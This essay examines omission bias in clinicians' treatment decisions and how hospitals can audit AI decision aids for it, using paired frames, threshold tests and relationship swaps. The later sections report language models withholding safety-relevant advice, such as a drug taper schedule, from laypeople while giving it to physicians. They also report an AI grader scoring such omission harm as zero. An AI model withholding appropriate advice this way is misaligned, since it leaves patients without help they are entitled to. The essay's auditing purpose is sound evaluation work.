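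The doctors did this well even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct in hindsight, compared with 60% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1. A hospital that compared only these accuracy figures might have concluded that the doctors' judgment added nothing.

One weakness is that a doctor's decision can affect the outcome. Admission makes a patient more likely to have an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, which counted as a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues reduced this problem by also counting deaths and readmissions among discharged patients. The problem was also smaller because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure.

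For omission bias, the test can show that a doctor's hesitation is based at least partly on knowledge, but it can't rule out bias. She may be good at sensing which patients will bleed and still give bleeding too much weight. A failed test doesn't prove bias either, because a value need not predict anything. If a patient refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds, for example, that doesn't mean transfusions are more dangerous for him.

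### Asking patients

Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 physicians and 61 patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation in Nova Scotia about how they would trade strokes against bleeds. On average, the patients would accept up to 17.4 extra bleeds per 100 people over two years of warfarin treatment, while the physicians would accept 10.3. The patients thought warfarin worthwhile if it prevented at least 1.8 strokes per 100 people, while the physicians required 2.5.

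Okumura, Inoue and colleagues (2015), in *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, found a similar gap with a different method, in which people chose between treatments with varying risks. Patients gave a disabling stroke 2.6 times the weight of a major bleed outside the skull. Physicians gave the two equal weight. (Some of the researchers worked for Janssen and Bayer, which sell an anticoagulant.)

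These results suggest that patients often do not share their doctors' fear of bleeding. But in *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues interviewed 96 patients and 96 physicians and found that the median person in both groups would accept 10 extra bleeds per 100 people to prevent three strokes. Patients' answers ranged from 0 to 100, and physicians' from 0 to 50. One cluster of patients would accept more than 35, but there was no comparable cluster of physicians.

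Some patients share the doctors' fear or feel it more strongly. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* describes a study in which adults with a history of cardiovascular disease would accept a 3.4-percentage-point rise in their risk of dying from a stroke or heart attack to lower their risk of dying from a bleed by one point. Both outcomes were deaths, so severity can't easily explain the difference. It looks like a dislike of death caused by treatment, much like the one Ritov and Baron found in their vaccine studies.

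Averages therefore can't show whether the man with the suspected clot shares his doctor's preference. She has to ask him, and he has to know the consequences of that preference. If she asks only whether he would rather avoid a drug that can cause bleeding, he is likely to say yes. He might answer differently if she added that avoiding it would make him more likely to die.

### Asking in more than one way

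Asking a doctor whether she endorses her preference may not reveal whether she does, because the form of the question can change the answer, as *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* shows. In this 2025 study, laypeople judged which of two programs for a fictional cancer was more ethical to fund. In each of nine pairs, one program saved more patients and the other spared patients a symptom such as chest pain or mouth sores.

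Some participants chose between the two programs or rated each one. Others did a matching task, in which the researchers left out one program's survival rate and participants filled in the rate that would make the two programs equally ethical. If someone said that the more painful program would need to save 80% of patients, and it actually saved more, the researchers counted this as a preference for that program.

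All these methods should give the same ranking, but they didn't. In the first study, the 149 participants favored the program that saved more lives in 85% of the matching judgments and 60% of the choices and ratings. In the second study, 138 students did the matching task and one of the other tasks at least 13 days apart. They favored the program that saved more lives in 59% of the matching judgments but only 44% of the choices and ratings, so the majority view depended on the task. Among students who expressed a preference both times, 40% to 51% reversed it, depending on the pair of programs.

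Some of these reversals may have been due to carelessness, since they went in both directions, though more often toward survival in the matching task. Students who did better on reasoning problems reversed somewhat less (a correlation of −0.25), which mildly supports the idea that reflection makes people's judgments more consistent.

In a third study, with 126 people, the program that saved more lives got higher ratings when people saw the two programs side by side, but not when they saw them one at a time. Ratings were much the same whether the disease or the treatment caused the suffering, so the study found no omission bias. However, each participant saw only one kind of suffering, and the researchers note that omission bias may appear only when people compare the two kinds. They also excluded about half of the participants for failing a comprehension check.

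These were laypeople judging an unfamiliar disease, and a specialist who has treated hundreds of clots may have firmer views. But the tuberculosis doctors whom Sreeramareddy and colleagues interviewed also gave very different thresholds depending on the question. A hospital should therefore ask a doctor both whether she would treat at a 15% risk and at what risk she would begin to treat. If she says she would not treat at 15% but would begin at 10%, she has contradicted herself. The hospital should show her the contradiction and ask which answer she stands by, because her endorsement means more once she has seen it.

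### Any similar patient

If a doctor withholds heparin from one man and gives it to another who seems to have the same risks and wishes, she should be able to name a difference that justifies it. An ulcer or a stated dread of bleeding would justify withholding it, because the same reason would apply to any patient with an ulcer or that fear. The fact that he came in the week after another of her patients died would not justify it.

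"I have known him for twenty years" is harder to judge. A doctor could apply it consistently by being equally cautious with everyone she has known for twenty years. Whether that satisfies the test depends on whether acquaintance is a good reason in itself, which people who disagree about special duties will also dispute. She can at least say what she has learned about him in that time. If she has learned that he never takes his tablets, another doctor could use the same fact.

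### What each position would accept

Someone who wants aids to correct clinicians' tendencies would rely mainly on the reversed default and on outcomes. They would give less weight to a doctor's endorsement, since people can sincerely defend a bias, and would treat knowing a patient only as a source of facts. They could let a patient's informed preference guide his own treatment, but not the next patient's.

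Defenders of clinicians' tendencies could object that reversing the default is an unfair test. If causing a death is worse than allowing one, a conscientious doctor might refuse to start a risky drug but leave it running if it had already been started. This defense is weaker in medicine than elsewhere, because the American Medical Association's ethics code treats withholding and withdrawing treatment as equivalent. These defenders think the best evidence that a tendency is a value is that the doctor endorses it on reflection. They would accept outcomes as a test of a doctor's predictions but not of her duties, and many would count a long relationship with the doctor as a relevant difference between patients.

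Supporters of open weights would check an aid's probabilities against outcomes and set its weights from the patient's answer. They would reverse the default mainly to show the patient when his choice depends on it. The doctor's endorsement would matter much less, except where an institution needs a default for patients who can't speak for themselves. They would accept different thresholds for similar illnesses if the patients wanted different things, but not if only their doctors' preferences differed.

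### Four cases

A doctor may withhold an anticoagulant because her last patient bled. Choudhry and colleagues found this pattern in Ontario, where most of the later patients were at high risk of stroke. One patient's bleed is usually almost no evidence about the next patient's risk, though it might be if it showed that the clinic monitors the drug badly. The doctor would probably have prescribed the drug to the same patient before the bleed, so she isn't treating similar patients alike. She is also unlikely to tell him that she is withholding it because someone else bled. Even a defender of caution would find little reason to preserve this reaction, so developers should try to stop an aid from learning it.

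It is less clear whether leaving a colleague's drug in place reflects a bias or a value. The doctor can reverse the default by asking herself whether she would prescribe the drug today if the patient weren't taking it. If she wouldn't, she may be showing status quo bias. But the patient has tolerated the drug so far, stopping it might have effects of its own, and the colleague may have had a good reason that isn't in the chart, which she could check by phone. She should also ask the patient, since Weir and colleagues found that doctors often don't know which drugs their patients want to stop. She can also consider whether she would leave the drug alone if a stranger had prescribed it. If she would question a stranger's prescription but not a friend's, she is putting politeness ahead of the patient's interests. Her records would show only that she renewed the drug, so an aid trained on them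 should flag the prescription for review and not treat her renewal as evidence that the drug works.

In the third case, a patient fears a risky operation and his doctor agrees to forgo it. Suppose the operation has a 4% chance of killing him, and his disease has a 10% chance of killing him without it. The doctor's decision increases his risk of death, just as it would if she had omission bias, but here the preference is his. She should make sure he understands both figures and has seen the options side by side. She could also ask whether he would cancel the operation if it were already booked for tomorrow. If he would, he has a settled preference, and all three positions can respect it. If he would go through with it, they need to talk further. Either way, an aid should record his fear as a fact about him. If it learns only that patients like him don't have the operation, it will discourage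 others who would have wanted it.

The last case is an optimistic prognosis for a patient whom the doctor has known for years. Outcomes matter most here because a prognosis is a prediction. The hospital can compare the doctor's forecasts, and those of a doctor who doesn't know the patient, with how long patients lived. It shouldn't assume that the familiar doctor is too hopeful, because in Christakis and Lamont's study longer relationships were associated with more pessimistic errors. Neither the patient's wishes nor the doctor's endorsement can make an optimistic forecast accurate, but the patient can decide how much he wants to hear, and the doctor can decide how gently to tell him. Developers should therefore train an aid on patients' outcomes or doctors' private estimates, not on what doctors told patients.

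### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital wants to test a language model that advises on treatment. The hospital writes 200 paired frames based on ordinary consultations, and clinicians check that the two versions in each pair are medically equivalent. The model answers every version in a separate conversation, so its first answer can't influence its second.

Of the 200 pairs, the model chooses inaction in both versions of 60, action in both versions of 10, and the same outcome in both versions of 130. The omission bias rate is therefore 30% and the action bias rate is 5%. The 95% interval for the omission bias rate is 24% to 37% by the Wilson method, which Lee and colleagues use.

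The 70 inconsistent pairs split 60 to 10, which would almost never happen if the model's inconsistencies were random. The difference between the two rates, 25 percentage points, measures the model's tendency toward inaction better than the 30% alone.

Because a model may tend to answer "no" regardless of the question, the hospital words half of the pairs so that "yes" means leaving things alone. A model that always answered "no" would then choose double inaction in half of the pairs and double action in the other half, and the gap would be zero.

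Excluding refusals can also distort the test. Lee and colleagues left out answers that their software couldn't interpret, which removed 11 of the 218 pairs for one model. That is reasonable for garbled text, but an aid that declines to answer leaves the default in place. If it declines mostly when the drug is dangerous, leaving out its refusals would hide the bias the hospital is testing for, so the hospital should count them separately.

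The hospital then trains the model on its clinicians' feedback and repeats the test, with these results:

| | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both | Lean toward inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 60 (30%) | 10 (5%) | 130 (65%) | 25 points |
| Model after training | 80 (40%) | 8 (4%) | 112 (56%) | 36 points |

Because the pairs are the same, the hospital can look at the ones that changed. Suppose 28 pairs became double inaction and 8 stopped being so. By McNemar's test, which Lee and colleagues used to compare prompts, chance would divide 36 changes this unevenly about once in 800 tries. A hospital that tests many versions of a model should set a stricter standard, because some versions will look worse by luck. It should also train a second copy on different feedback, such as ratings based on patients' outcomes. If that copy changes just as much,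 the clinicians' feedback wasn't the cause.

Clinicians should answer the same items as the model, or the hospital won't know whether the model has copied their tendency or exaggerated it. But people remember what they have just said, and *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* warns that when someone sees both versions of an item in a row, the first decision can become the status quo for the second. The hospital could wait two weeks between versions, or show each version to a different group of clinicians.

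If different groups of clinicians see the two versions, the hospital can't tell which clinicians are inconsistent, but it can still calculate the overall lean. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) describes a method that assumes some people always follow the default and others have a consistent preference, so anyone who chooses against the default must prefer that choice. For example, if clinicians treat in 45% of cases when the default is to wait, and withhold treatment in 35% when the default is to treat, the remaining 20% of decisions follow the default. If some clinicians act in both versions, the calculation gives the omission bias rate minus the action bias rate, which is the measure in the table's last column. In this example, the clinicians' lean is 20 points. The model's lean was close to that before training, at 25 points, and well above it afterwards, at 36.

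It is harder to tell from the same two groups what people who follow the default would want if they had to choose. One could assume that they have the same preferences as everyone else. *Time is Knowledge* instead used data on defaults and Covid vaccination to test a method based on how long people took to decide. The method was better than two others at predicting what people chose when there was no default.

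### Checking the threshold

An aid that advises against anticoagulants for every patient, whatever the default, would pass the paired-frame test. The hospital therefore also needs to know the clot risk at which the aid begins to recommend treatment. To find it, the hospital can give the aid the same case many times, changing only the stated probability of a clot, and note where the advice switches.

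If the aid recommends treatment only above a 25% risk, it implicitly treats a missed case as 0.75/0.25, or 3, times as bad as a needless treatment. Suppose the hospital's patients, after a proper explanation, say a missed case is 9 times as bad. They would want treatment above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the aid gives the wrong advice to everyone whose risk is between 10% and 25%. For 1,000 patients with a 15% risk, its advice to wait does as much extra harm, by their own weights, as 500 needless treatments.

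The mismatch shows that the aid isn't using these patients' weights, but not why. The aid may have learned clinicians' fear of bleeding, or it may be discounting the stated probability. The hospital also shouldn't reset the threshold to 10% for everyone. When answers vary as much as those Alonso-Coello and colleagues collected, a single threshold would suit many patients badly. The hospital could instead use 10% as a starting point for patients who haven't stated a ratio.

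### Swapping the relationship

To test for relational risk judgments, the hospital can write two versions of a case that differ only in whether the doctor met the patient today or has treated him for twenty years. The aid should give a probability and a recommendation separately, because the relationship could affect either.

Suppose the aid estimates an average risk of 15% in both versions of 100 cases, but recommends heparin for 62 of the new patients and 48 of the long-known ones. The relationship has then changed the level of risk at which the aid recommends treatment. If the average estimate instead rose from 15% for new patients to 19% for long-known ones, the hospital could check its records to see whether long-known patients with similar charts do have more clots. The shift would be a distortion only if the records didn't support it.

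*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) offers a model for such a test, although it studied how language models choose a physician for a patient. Each model chose among five physicians whose details, such as name, patient rating and fee, varied at random, while specialty, board certification and distance stayed the same. The researchers used several names for each combination of gender and ethnicity and planned a placebo test to check that the particular name made no difference. A hospital could likewise describe the long relationship in several ways, and could also change something irrelevant, such as the weekday of the visit. If changing the weekday alters the recommendation in 10 cases out of 100, a gap of 14 in 100 between old and new patients is much weaker evidence that the relationship affects the recommendations.

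A third version could add a fact the doctor has learned over the years, such as that the man never complains. The aid should respond to that fact, and it should respond just as much if the man's wife reports it to a doctor who has never met him.

A test can also vary who is asking. *IatroBench* (2026) gave language models the same clinical problems, worded as if they came from either a physician or a layperson. For actions that conflicted with safety rules, models gave the appropriate advice 13.1 percentage points less often to laypeople than to physicians. One model gave a doctor a schedule for gradually reducing a drug but withheld it from a patient. The model evidently had the information in both cases, so an audit that used only doctors' questions would have missed the omission.

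### When the answer key has the same bias

Many tests of medical AI compare its advice with answers written by clinicians. If those clinicians share a bias, an aid scores higher by sharing it too. Suppose the clinicians who write the answer key for 200 cases wrongly withhold treatment in 40 of them. An aid that copies them scores 100%, while one that gets every case right scores 80%. Adding raters won't help if they share the bias, and high agreement between them will make the key look more trustworthy than it is.

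Using an AI system as the grader can cause the same problem. In *IatroBench*, a structured evaluation found harm from omissions in many of the models' answers, but the main AI judge scored that harm as zero in 86.6% of those cases.

Records of what happened to patients also reflect clinicians' judgment. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this judgment can enter both the information an aid uses and the outcome it tries to predict. For example, a doctor who suspects an infection orders tests, and the aid can use the order itself as a sign that something is wrong. The paper cites research on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models using only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, did almost as well as published models with full records.

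An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals of a dangerous reaction to infection, had a performance score of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The score fell to 0.47 after researchers excluded predictions made once there was evidence that doctors were planning treatment. An updated version lost much less in a similar comparison, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so aids don't have to depend this much on doctors' suspicions. An aid that does will be least useful for the patients doctors overlook, and those are the patients it is supposed to help when doctors fail to act.

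Paired frames avoid part of the problem because they need no answer key. The hospital compares the model's two answers, so it can detect a lean toward inaction even if every clinician there shares it. For tests that do need a key, Yang, Jiao and colleagues describe a way to keep hindsight out of it. Reviewers see only the information available at a given moment, such as 6 a.m. on the third day after an operation, with no hint of whether the patient later had a complication. This would stop reviewers from calling a decision wrong just because it turned out badly, but it wouldn't remove a reluctance to treat that they all share.

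The hospital can test the answer key for that reluctance before using it. One group of clinicians answers cases in which the patient has not started the drug, and another group answers the same cases with the drug just started. If the first group answers "don't start" and the second answers "don't stop" for the same patient, at least one group's key is a poor standard for the aid. Patients' stated weights and later outcomes can then help the hospital decide which.
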